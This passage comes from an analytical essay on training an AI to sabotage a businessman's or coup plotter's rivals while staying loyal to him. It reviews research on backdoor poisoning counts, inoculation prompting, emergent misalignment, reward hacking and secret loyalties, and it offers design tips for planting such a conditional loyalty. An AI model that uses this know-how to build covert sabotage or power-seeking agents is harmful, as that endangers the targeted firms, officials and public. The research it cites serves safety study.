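No study has tested these explanations directly, and the existing studies differ in their models, data, length of training and test questions all at once. A useful experiment would train copies of one model on the same bad medical advice, mixed with equal amounts of either ordinary chat or good advice on other subjects, and test each copy on questions with and without a medical theme. For now, the distinctness of the cue and the choice of harmless data both look like plausible reasons for the disagreement, and the difference in tests certainly explains some of it.

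Honest chat in the training data would mainly help the owner's AI pass an ordinary test. He could use Kaczér and colleagues' score to choose among honest examples about his money, favouring answers that a thoroughly ruthless model would be unlikely to give.

### Harmless training after the harm

A developer might instead try to repair a model after it has learned to do harm. Wang and colleagues tested their quick repair of the insecure-code model mainly with general questions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair on a larger scale and also tested the model with the coding cue. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat.

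After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is about ten of the 2,400 sampled (800 from each of three models), and these were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second source of chat data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 harmless examples.

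The effect is real but small. By comparison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when the same cue was present after training on the mixture with 90% insecure code. Later training on unrelated chat therefore seems to have removed nearly all the harm, even when the cue was present. This somewhat supports Banerjee's point about loyalties planted partway through a training run, although here the harm wore off rather than a loyalty.

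*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with claims about repair. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, mostly because the responses differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could make the models misaligned, repair them and make them misaligned again several times. Length may have been an accidental cue, so that the model seemed to reform when it had only learned which answers should be short. This mechanism is a guess, but an owner who adds a few short, honest examples about his accounts should check that the AI is still honest when it writes him a long report.

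The case nearest to commercial practice had no planted cue. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that learned during reinforcement learning to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The models also became misaligned more broadly. The team then gave them safety training based on human preferences, using chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but remained in agentic tasks, where the model takes actions over many steps. Up to 70% of the original effect remained on some of these agentic tests.

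In this case, the harm depended on the kind of work the model was doing, because the safety training had covered only one of the two kinds. An AI that sabotages companies and manages money would do agentic work in both roles. If its owner tested its loyalty by talking to it, he would be testing it in the setting where it was least likely to betray him.

### A principal who resembles the targets

These results make the conditional policy look easier to learn than the medical experiment suggested. Models learned to condition their behavior on tags, a phrase about ducks, a programming template and the presence of fish, sometimes without contrast examples. If every sabotage example clearly labels its target as a rival, the AI has a fair chance of learning to tie harm to that label.

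The sea questions show how an AI trained to harm only outsiders could still betray its owner. If all the targets in the sabotage examples are trading firms, the model may treat a prompt about the accounts of its owner's trading firm as related to those examples, much as the maritime industry is related to poisoned cod. The rates in the recipe experiment were low, but an AI that runs a business makes many decisions. At 1.4% per decision, the lowest of the three marine figures, the chance of at least one betrayal in 100 independent decisions is about 76%.

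A plotter might be in a worse position than a businessman, because his targets would be officials, officers and party colleagues, and he is probably one himself. He could add examples in which the AI serves an official faithfully because that official is the principal, much like adding safe fish recipes to the recipe experiment. That experiment had no such examples, so no one has measured how well they would work or how many he would need.

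These conditions also differ from loyalty in a way that better examples of the same kind would not fix. The experiments made harm depend on *x*, the input as a whole, whereas loyalty requires it to depend on *t*, the person who would be hurt. The difference matters whenever a task involves both the owner and an outsider. If the owner asks how the sabotage of a rival is going, the prompt contains every cue that the AI associates with harm, but the person reading the answer is the owner. The models in these studies misbehaved towards whoever was asking once the cue was present, so an AI with that kind of condition could handle its owner's accounts honestly and still lie to him about the sabotage.

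## How many examples a condition needs

In the odds calculation, five loyal examples were enough to make the conditional policy the most likely one, but the probabilities behind that number were invented. Security researchers have measured how many documents an attacker must slip into a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. A backdoor is a conditional policy, so their counts are a rough guide to how much data a condition needs.

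### 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into each model's training text. Each doctored document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger string, then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text everywhere else.

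Models of every size learned this from 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If models needed a fixed share, the largest would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Diluting the documents with more ordinary text seems to have had little effect by itself, since the two smaller sizes gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount. That makes it less likely that two effects cancelled out, with extra text diluting the lesson and larger models learning it from fewer examples.

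The trigger was an odd string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so it was a very strong cue. In the medical experiment, where the cue was probably weaker, the proportion of good answers did matter. The number of examples needed may therefore not stay constant when a condition is hard for the model to recognise.

### Counts in fine-tuning

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Each data set contained harmful answers to requests with the trigger, an equal number of refusals to requests without it, and harmless conversations. Increasing the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many harmful answers the model needed. The team summarised the results with a fitted formula,

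success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of harmful ones. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 harmful examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over this range.

One model, trained on 100 harmful answers among 1,000 examples, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and with none that lacked it. It complied 7% of the time when the request had a similar-looking false trigger. So a hundred examples can teach a fairly precise condition, at least when the condition is a fixed phrase.

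Each harmful answer had a matching refusal, and nearly all the extra clean data consisted of harmless conversations. So the owner of the trading firm can't learn from this experiment whether 100 harmful answers need 100 refusals or whether ten would be enough.

GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples than Llama to learn the same backdoor, which was to answer in German after a trigger. It needed 50 to 90 triggered examples to exceed 80% success, again with data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. OpenAI has published too few details about its fine-tuning service to explain the difference.

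### How long the condition lasts

Further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its training on ordinary text. The switching declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the doctored examples into the earlier training. In one run, the model at first also switched after some false triggers. Training on ordinary text soon corrected this, but the response to the real trigger lasted much longer, so for a while the ordinary text made the condition more precise.

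When Llama was trained on all the harmful examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones, its compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero. Training aimed at the behaviour itself worked faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on about 100 examples of answering German questions in English, its trigger made it respond in German less than 30% of the time, even though none of those examples contained the trigger.

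If an AI usually sabotages people but is loyal to its principal, later training that doesn't involve the principal might gradually weaken that exception too. These experiments don't test this, because the exception in them was an unusual behaviour and the later training restored normal conduct.

Twenty harmful examples could plant a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, but not after a long run of harmless examples, and the team has no good explanation for this. They caution that they studied only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more data. Their example of a complex behaviour is an AI agent that takes malicious actions in particular contexts, and corporate sabotage fits that description fairly well.

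### What contrast examples add

Researchers trained conditional behaviours on much larger data sets before anyone had measured how few examples were enough. In an early case, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used about 1,500 to 6,200 problems, depending on the task, and did not look for a minimum. Four-fifths of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game. This taught the models to respond to the password itself rather than to anything odd in the prompt.

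The condition was easy to undo. For tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer without the password often restored most of the hidden skill, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred answers. The models were regaining a skill they had before the locking, much as the insecure-code model returned to its earlier behavior after training on a little secure code.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) provide newer counts, using a user's name as the trigger. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can pass a trait to another copy of itself through such data. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists that the original model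 had written for other users to the training data, the fresh copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and 0% otherwise.

Training longer on the original 5,000 lists had no effect, and training on 20 times as many lists for Michael produced German at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every example contains both the name and the number task, either could explain the German, and training tends to link it to the task. The test questions had nothing to do with number lists, so little or no German appeared. The added lists had the same task without German, which left the name as the explanation.

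Contrast examples therefore protected other users and also brought out a behaviour that the model would not otherwise have shown, whereas diluting the bad medical advice with twelve parts good advice had nearly eliminated it. The name probably explains the difference, because it explicitly marked every German example and nothing comparable marked the medical ones. An AI trained only to sabotage rivals' supply chains might likewise learn to associate harm with supply-chain work. Adding examples of honest supply-chain work for its owner could then tie the harm more closely to the rivals. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the other training data in task and format, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce it.

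A smaller experiment in the same study used bird names. The team fine-tuned models on 600 answers that gave Michael obsolete names from an 1838 book. Training on such names can lead a model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona, but at most 10% of answers to Michael showed it. After the team added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, the rate was 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma 3 4B. With 100 obsolete names instead of 600 and the same total number of examples, Gemma's rate was 7.7%, so the contrast examples didn't make up for having too few examples of the behaviour.

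The team also tested harmful behaviour, with a weaker result. They used 970 examples. A fifth showed reward hacking under an instruction that asked for it, and the rest showed normal answers under an ordinary instruction. Qwen's misalignment rate under the reward-hacking instruction was 15.7%, compared with 6.7% when all the examples showed reward hacking. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

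*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment without contrast examples, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with a trigger. The trigger was a code, a date, an unusual persona or a number. On a scale where higher scores mean misbehaviour is more confined to the trigger, the average was only 19.9, and the number scored 8.2. Adding a training term that preserved the model's default persona raised the scores to between 57 and 65, and the model misbehaved about as much as before when the trigger was present. Saxena's tags had also done little to contain bad financial advice in the same model.

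| Study | Behaviour | Condition | Examples of the behaviour | Contrast examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Odd string | 250 | Ordinary training text | Learned at every size; 100 examples failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Answers in German | Trigger phrase | 50–90 | English answers | Over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Three odd words | 100 | Equal number of refusals | 96% with trigger, 0% without |
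| Greenblatt and colleagues | Full skill at a task | Password | About 1,500–6,200 | Same problems, wrong password or none | Learned; minimum not measured |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answers in German | User's name | 5,000 lists of numbers | None | 0% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answers in German | User's name | 5,000 lists of numbers | 100,000 | 72% for that name, 0% for others |
| Clarke and colleagues | Nineteenth-century persona | User's name | 600 | 20,000 | 72–77% for that name |
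| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | Broad misalignment | Code, date, persona or number | 6,000 | None | Only weakly tied to the trigger |

The number-list experiment needed far more examples than the others, probably because the lists conveyed the German only indirectly. Even there, contrast examples were not always essential. With 100,000 lists for Michael and no others, Gemma answered in German 74% of the time in one run.

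### Why hundreds and not five

These counts differ from the five in the odds calculation partly because they measure different things. The five were loyal examples, and they only had to determine which of two policies the AI followed, both of which it could already carry out. The 250 documents had to teach a new behaviour as well as tie it to a trigger. The nearest equivalent for the owner would be an AI that usually sabotages people but makes an exception for him. A commercial model already served its users faithfully before any of this training, so he might need fewer examples than someone who has to teach a model to write gibberish.

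The rest of the gap probably comes from how gradient descent works. In the odds calculation, one doctored document would be strong evidence for the backdoor, because ordinary text almost never turns into hundreds of random fragments after a particular string, but 100 such documents weren't enough. The count also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 triggered examples to pass 80% success at the lowest setting and only 20 at a setting 16 times as high. A larger step doesn't add information to an example, so the count seems to depend more on how far the weights have to move than on how much evidence the data contain.

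Souly and colleagues found that when they put more doctored examples into each training step, the model needed more of them in total. They similarly suspect that the model has to train on such data for a certain number of successive steps.

The gradient model can produce roughly the right number of examples. If each outsider example initially raises the log-odds of harm by 0.2, the chance of harm to outsiders rises from 0.25% to 80% after about 57 examples, however many bits it takes to describe the condition. But the 0.2 is invented, and the model exaggerates the effect of the learning rate. In the model, a learning rate 16 times as large would cut the count by a factor of 16, whereas the real count fell by a factor of 4.5.

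Five is therefore better seen as a minimum for a learner that extracts all the evidence from each example. The calculation was right about the effect of adding ordinary text. Text without the trigger fits both policies, and adding more of it hardly changed how many doctored documents real models needed.

If this carries over to loyalty, the owner wouldn't need to add examples about himself each time he added examples of sabotage. A few hundred examples about him might be enough, provided the AI could easily recognise him in them.

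### A person as the condition

Clarke and colleagues showed that a person's name can serve as a condition. They also trained a single model to learn five such conditions at once, each pairing a different name with a different language. But a name is only text, so the training gave the model no way to tell one Michael from another, or from someone else who typed the name. Michael was also the person making the request, whereas loyalty depends on who would be hurt.

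Greenblatt and colleagues tested a condition that requires combining two clues by giving each subject its own password. The models had to check whether the password matched the subject. They learned this less well than a single password, particularly when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. An account held through the owner's holding company could cause similar trouble.

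Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that loyalty to one politician took far more examples to learn than a response to a fixed phrase, and that without contrast examples the loyalty spread to similar politicians. The loyal behaviour was also more complex, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra examples were needed because the condition was a person. An experiment could measure this by keeping a harmless behaviour, such as answering in German, and changing only the condition, first from a phrase to a name, then to a person whom the model has to recognise from context.

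The spread to similar politicians resembles how harm spread from fish recipes to questions about the sea, but its consequences would be different. An AI that was loyal to everyone similar to its owner would fail to sabotage some of his rivals and might help them. This would defeat the purpose of the training without making the AI ruthless to him.

### Code for disfavoured groups

Researchers planted the condition on purpose in all these experiments, but a model in public use may have acquired one by accident. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security firm CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The firm gave it 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, running each combination five times. Without a description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when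 the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the task. The code was also less secure when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

This is unusually close to a condition based on who gets hurt, because the flawed code would harm the people named in the prompt. However, the evidence is not very strong. Running fifty tasks five times gives 250 answers per description. If those answers were independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% would be about 2.2 standard errors. With 121 descriptions, about three would differ from the baseline by that much by chance, and CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why the worst results involved groups the Chinese government disfavours.

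Press coverage of CrowdStrike's earlier tests showed larger differences. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported flawed answers to about 23% of standard requests, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported 42.1% for projects on behalf of Islamic State. The second figure is weak evidence of political bias, because a model might handle requests from Islamic State badly for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about such behaviour largely without evidence.

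No independent team seems to have repeated the coding test. The nearest check, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared models' answers to political questions. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the other models' on a set of 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, but not on a set of 100 about American politics. Answers from a copy hosted by Amazon didn't differ on either set, which suggests that the behaviour can vary between deployments of the same model. The comparison models were mostly Western, and the study didn't examine code.

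CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for anyone. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have given it negative associations with groups such as Tibetans and Uyghurs, which affected its code as a form of emergent misalignment. If so, the model needed no examples of bad code written for these groups, and example counts from experiments with planted triggers would overestimate how much data this kind of condition needs. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

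## Loyal ruthlessness as a single trait

The owner may want an AI with a single goal, which is to advance his interests. A good bodyguard likewise protects his employer, and both his violence and his restraint follow from that. The discussion so far has treated loyalty as an exception that an AI must learn on top of a rule of harm, but an AI that learned to advance its owner's interests and applied that goal everywhere would have no exception to learn.

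In the notation used for the two policies, let V(*a*) be the extent to which an act *a* advances the principal's interests. The single goal is then

L(*x*) = the available act *a* with the largest V(*a*)

L prescribes sabotaging a rival because it raises the principal's profits, and rules out skimming from the principal's account because it makes him poorer. The formula doesn't test whether *t* is an outsider, but the AI still has to know who the principal is, because V depends on him.

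L differs slightly from the conditional policy C. C harms outsiders whenever harm is convenient, while L leaves a rival's clerk alone if ruining him would gain the owner nothing. L might also do things the owner would resent, such as hiding a loss from him so that he doesn't panic and sell.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives some reasons to think that models could easily acquire such a goal, even by accident. Anthropic's model Claude knows who made it, so loyalty to its creators adds little complexity to what it already represents about itself. Such loyalty is also common among the people and fictional characters in training data. The essay also argues that loyalty is more likely than a more complex goal to become fixed if a model has this self-knowledge before it starts behaving in training so as to preserve its goals. These reasons are plausible,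 but the essay does not test them.

### The cost of naming the principal

An agent that harms people whenever it is convenient presumably does so for some purpose, most obviously its own advantage. Uniform ruthlessness is then the goal "advance my own interests", and loyal ruthlessness is the goal "advance my principal's interests". Most of the difference in their description length is the bits needed to specify who the principal is.

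That difficulty depends on how the training identifies the principal. The counts below are illustrative, and the last column uses the 4.25 bits per loyal example from the odds calculation.

| What the description has to pick out | Bits | Starting odds against loyalty | Loyal examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 billion people | 33 | 8 billion to 1 | 8 |
| One of 2,000 people who could plausibly plant a loyalty | 11 | 2,000 to 1 | 3 |
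| One of eight roles, such as user or maker | 3 | 8 to 1 | 1 |

The essay argues that the list of plausible principals is short enough for auditors to check. A short list also makes the principal easy to specify. The head of a famous company should be very easy to specify to a pretrained model, and the owner of an obscure trading firm somewhat harder. The owner could make it easier by putting his name at the top of every prompt, but someone else could then impersonate him.

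Specifying the owner's "interests" can also add to the description length. Someone has to decide whether the AI should obey the owner's instructions or pursue his values, whether it should rely on his beliefs or its own, and whether it should serve the man who trained it or the man he has since become. The essay lists many questions of this kind. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has an everyday notion of somebody's interests, which is probably good enough for bookkeeping. Each yes-or-no question that ordinary usage leaves open takes one bit to settle. If the owner settles none of them, he adds nothing to the description length, but the answers will then depend on the learning process.

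The comparison is different if ruthlessness means malice without a purpose, like that of the toxic persona. Such malice needs no beneficiary, so it may have the shortest description of all, but the training data are then evidence against it. Sabotage examples had a ratio of 1 in the odds calculation because both policies prescribed the same act. Suppose instead that every example offers four ways to hurt a rival, only one of which helps the owner, and that a loyal AI picks that one with probability 0.95 while an aimlessly malicious AI picks it with probability 0.25. The ratio is then 3.8, or about 1.9 bits, so 11 such examples overcome a 20-bit handicap even though none of them offers a chance to hurt the owner.

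A selfish AI that expects a reward for useful sabotage would do the same thing, so these examples count only against aimless malice. The owner still needs examples in which the AI could benefit by acting against his interests.

### The same code with a reason attached

The single-goal argument assumes that models infer the motive behind a harmful act. The control groups in the insecure-code experiment suggest that they do something like this. In one, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers and changed only the requests, so that users openly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become similarly misaligned.

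As another control, the team trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models did things the original model would have refused to do, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models were broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that emergent misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent, not just on the content of its answers.

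The compliance control resembles the owner's case more closely than the experiments with bad medical advice or poisoned fish do. An assistant that answers a harmful request serves the person asking, and any victim is likely to be somebody else, as with sabotage on an owner's behalf. The classroom control is a cleaner comparison because its answers are identical to the originals, but it has no victim, so it tests only the effect of the stated reason.

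The compliance control differs from sabotage in who does the harm, and this may matter. An assistant that explains how to commit a fraud leaves a human to carry it out, while an AI agent that plants faults in a rival's software does the damage itself, probably while deceiving the rival's staff. That could suggest a worse character to the model, even if the owner's request explains the sabotage.

A fairly direct test would extend the classroom design by pairing one set of sabotage answers with three different contexts and training a model on each version. In the first, the owner asks for the sabotage and explains how it helps him. In the second, a stranger asks for it. In the third, the AI does it unprompted while working on something else. If the apparent reason for the sabotage determines what a model learns, the three models should differ in how often they cheat the owner, even though none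 has seen an example in which he could lose anything.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Developers can deliberately give a model a reason for the bad behaviour in its training examples. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to those examples that asks for the behaviour or describes the model as having it. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams developed the method at about the same time.

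Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first show the effect on harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capitals. When later told to be concise, the model answered in English capitals 2% of the time. The figure was 75% if every training example had begun with an instruction to always respond in Spanish. If the instruction had asked for capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish 96% of the time. In both cases, the model mainly kept the habit that the training instruction had not asked for.

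They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, one showed reward hacking, and one expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced general misalignment in all three cases. The models went on writing insecure code without it, which is just the combination the owner wants, since he needs the sabotage and not the malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data, and that the sentence explains it away. (It is a little worrying for the owner that bad taste in music was enough to suggest malign intent.)

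The instruction has to describe the behaviour. A longer version also worked. It said that the model's code often contained a subtle error but that the model was helpful, honest and harmless outside code. A near-copy that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The longer version states a conditional policy in plain English, as would an instruction saying that the AI sabotages its owner's rivals and serves him faithfully.

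In the gradient model, this works because the instruction reduces how far training has to shift the log-odds of harm. Suppose the instruction alone already makes the AI harm outsiders half the time. The log-odds then start at 0 during training instead of −6, and reaching 95% takes a shift of 3 instead of 9. With the weak cue (*s* = 0.3), 92% of any shift still carries over to the principal. Once the instruction is removed, the log-odds of harming him are about −3.2, a 4% chance, compared with 90% without inoculation. If the instruction already produces harm 90% of the time, his risk ends at about 0.5%.

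On this account, instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly should protect better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that they usually do. They compared how strongly each instruction elicited a behaviour before training with how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlations were 0.57 for both cheating on programming tests and agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit, and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In another model, some instructions worked even though none had elicited any cheating before training. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot, as when an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced undue agreement much more than an instruction to respond as if it was.

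The gradient model wrongly predicts that outsiders would be nearly as safe as the principal once the instruction is removed, with a 5% chance of harm. In fact, the inoculated models kept writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that their instruction targeted broad misalignment rather than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. If an owner asked specifically for sabotage in every training example, his AI might sabotage nobody unless he asked again.

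The method also seems to work in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it to reduce the misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude. The Anthropic team's explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with being misaligned, and that the instruction interrupts this association. Models may associate sabotage for an employer with treachery less strongly than they do poisoning a user, but the reward hacking results don't show whether this is so.

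### When the reason becomes a cue

Dubiński and colleagues asked the usual general questions with a prompt that repeated or resembled the training instruction that was supposed to explain the harmful behaviour. They found that the behaviour often persisted under these prompts.

| Behaviour in the training data | Reason in the training prompts | Model | Misaligned answers with a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
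| Insecure code | Teaching and similar purposes | GPT-4.1 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code | Teaching and similar purposes | GPT-4o | 0.3% |
| Insecure code | The assistant is malicious and evil | GPT-4.1 | up to 31% |
| Answers that match Hitler's biography | The assistant plays an unexpected character | GPT-4.1 | 13% |
| Lies about trivia, written by GPT-4.1 | The assistant lies only about trivia | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
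| Lies about trivia, written by another model | The assistant lies only about trivia | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% |

The classroom version of GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers without a related prompt, so Betley and colleagues' control result holds for ordinary questions. But the stated reason did not remove all the harm from the model. The small effect in GPT-4o may mean that models differ in how much a stated reason affects them, or that the researchers didn't find the right cue.

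The trivia results fit the single-goal argument least well. The training instruction described the lies as specific to trivia questions and told the model to be truthful and helpful about everything else. The model had written the lies itself in response to that instruction, so it should already have given them high probability. Yet with the instruction present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to trivia. A reason that seems complete to a human reader may only partly keep gradient descent from changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

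Adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced misalignment in a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, where the instruction described the lies as a kind of game. With the cue present, the model gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on plain lies, but 3.1% of the time when each training answer included reasoning that put the lie in context, for example by noting that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training on similar data without the reasoning gave a rate of 6.3%, so something about the format seems to account for much of the drop. An owner could have his AI write down, before each act of sabotage, how the act helps him.

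The cues were hard to predict. GPT-4.1 trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved when a prompt described it as a maximally truth-seeking AI, although the original model and one trained on secure code did not. After inoculation with the role-play instruction, nine of ten models mostly stopped claiming to be Hitler when they had no opening instruction. When the role-play instruction was restored, they claimed to be Hitler almost 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Some also made the claim when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

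This is a particular problem for loyalty because the AI could learn to treat the owner's name as a cue for harm. If the owner explains the sabotage by naming himself as its beneficiary, his name appears in every harmful example, and he is the person most likely to use prompts that contain it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented general misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it afterwards. The owner can guard against this by adding the same explanation to the top of honest examples about his own accounts, so that his name no longer predicts harm.

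### Soldiers, henchmen and bodyguards

An explanation may work better if it fits a character the model already knows. In the experiment with the Hitler answers, which Dubiński and colleagues take from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), the model was trained on 90 biographical answers. It added a name and a good deal of misaligned conduct, which it must have taken largely from pretraining. The training data specified little more than which character to use and when to use it.

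A character can also limit how far new training spreads. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice answers in German and one called Bob answers in Spanish. They then trained the model only on German answers. Bob began to answer in German too when the examples described the model as a helpful assistant, but still answered in Spanish when they described it as Alice. Naming Alice prevented the spread only when the researchers had first taught the model that she answers in German. Presumably the model already assigned a high probability to German from Alice, so gradient descent changed its other behavior less. Naming Alice limited the spread less in a related experiment where she wrote in capitals.

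Extending this to loyalty is conjecture. Soldiers, henchmen and bodyguards in pretraining text are typically both harsh to outsiders and faithful to someone. If a model already associates both traits with bodyguards, training it as a bodyguard to harm attackers should do little to make it dangerous to the client. The owner would be selecting a character type that appears thousands of times in the pretraining text, and would only have to specify himself as the person it is loyal to.

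The same texts also contain many traitors. Henchmen in fiction often turn on their masters near the end, mercenaries change sides for better pay, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. A model that imitates henchmen accurately would imitate some of this. It might betray its owner when he is losing or has mistreated it, since henchmen in stories tend to desert then, even if it was reliable while he was winning. A few dozen tests of its honesty with money would not reveal this.

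Another reason for doubt is that harmful training strengthened villainous persona features. Training on examples of sabotage at an owner's request could activate a villain persona, a bodyguard persona or some mixture. The result probably depends on details of the examples, including how much the AI seems to enjoy the work.

### What obedience leaves open

Even if models infer a reason for the harm, they may infer one other than loyalty, because several characters fit the same examples of sabotage.

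| Character | Why it harms the rival | The owner's money | A rival tells it to rob the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | It harms anyone | At risk | Probably robs him |
| Obedient assistant | Somebody asked | Safe unless someone asks for it | Robs him |
| Enemy of the rival firms | It is hostile to those firms | Safe unless he buys one | Refuses |
| Bully | The rival could not fight back | Safe while he is strong | Depends on his strength |
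| Loyal agent | It helps the owner | Safe | Refuses |

The compliance control is better evidence for the obedient assistant than for the loyal agent. Its models helped whoever asked, so they give no reason to think that a model would refuse a rival's order to rob its owner. The essay on hidden loyalties describes one form of loyalty as working much better, or ignoring the usual limits, when the AI believes a task comes from its principal. A model that drops its limits for everyone doesn't treat its principal differently in this way.

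In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more with harmful requests unrelated to its training.

A businessman may need only obedience from his AI. If he is the only person who can give it instructions, he can protect himself with a password and need not care whether it would be loyal to him without one. A coup plotter has a harder problem, because his AI would work throughout an army or a civil service, where thousands of people give orders and some of them would order it to arrest him. He would have to train it to refuse those orders.

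### Loyalty to the wrong thing

The essay distinguishes between two AIs whose principal cares about animal welfare. One cares about animal welfare itself, while the other cares about the principal's interests, which happen to include animal welfare. They act alike until the principal changes his mind. Similarly, an AI trained to sabotage six rival firms might have learned to serve its owner or only to oppose those six. If the owner buys one of the firms, an AI that learned only to oppose them would keep sabotaging it.

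Ordinary training data will also seldom determine whether an AI learns loyalty to a person, an organisation or an office. While an owner runs his firm, an AI would act the same way whether it had learned to serve him, the firm or whoever runs the firm. After a boardroom coup, an AI that had learned to serve whoever runs the firm would work for his successor, and it might be quite ruthless to the ousted owner, who would now be an outsider. If a president loses an election, whether his AI helps him stay in power could depend on whether it is loyal to him or to the office.

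Loyalty can also become too broad, as in Banerjee's example of an AI that supports authoritarian regimes in general, or in Lamerton and Roger's experiment with politicians. This failure is milder for the principal than uniform ruthlessness.

Genuine loyalty limits how badly things can go. According to the essay, a principal's interests are bound up with his family, his associates and his legacy, so an AI devoted to them has reason to preserve much of the present world. It also needs him alive and able to think so that it can find out what he wants, and it would avoid acts he would condemn. An AI that misunderstood some of his wishes might therefore cost him money or deceive him for his own good, but it would be unlikely to want him dead. None of this protects him if the AI learned a different goal that only looked like loyalty while he was training it.

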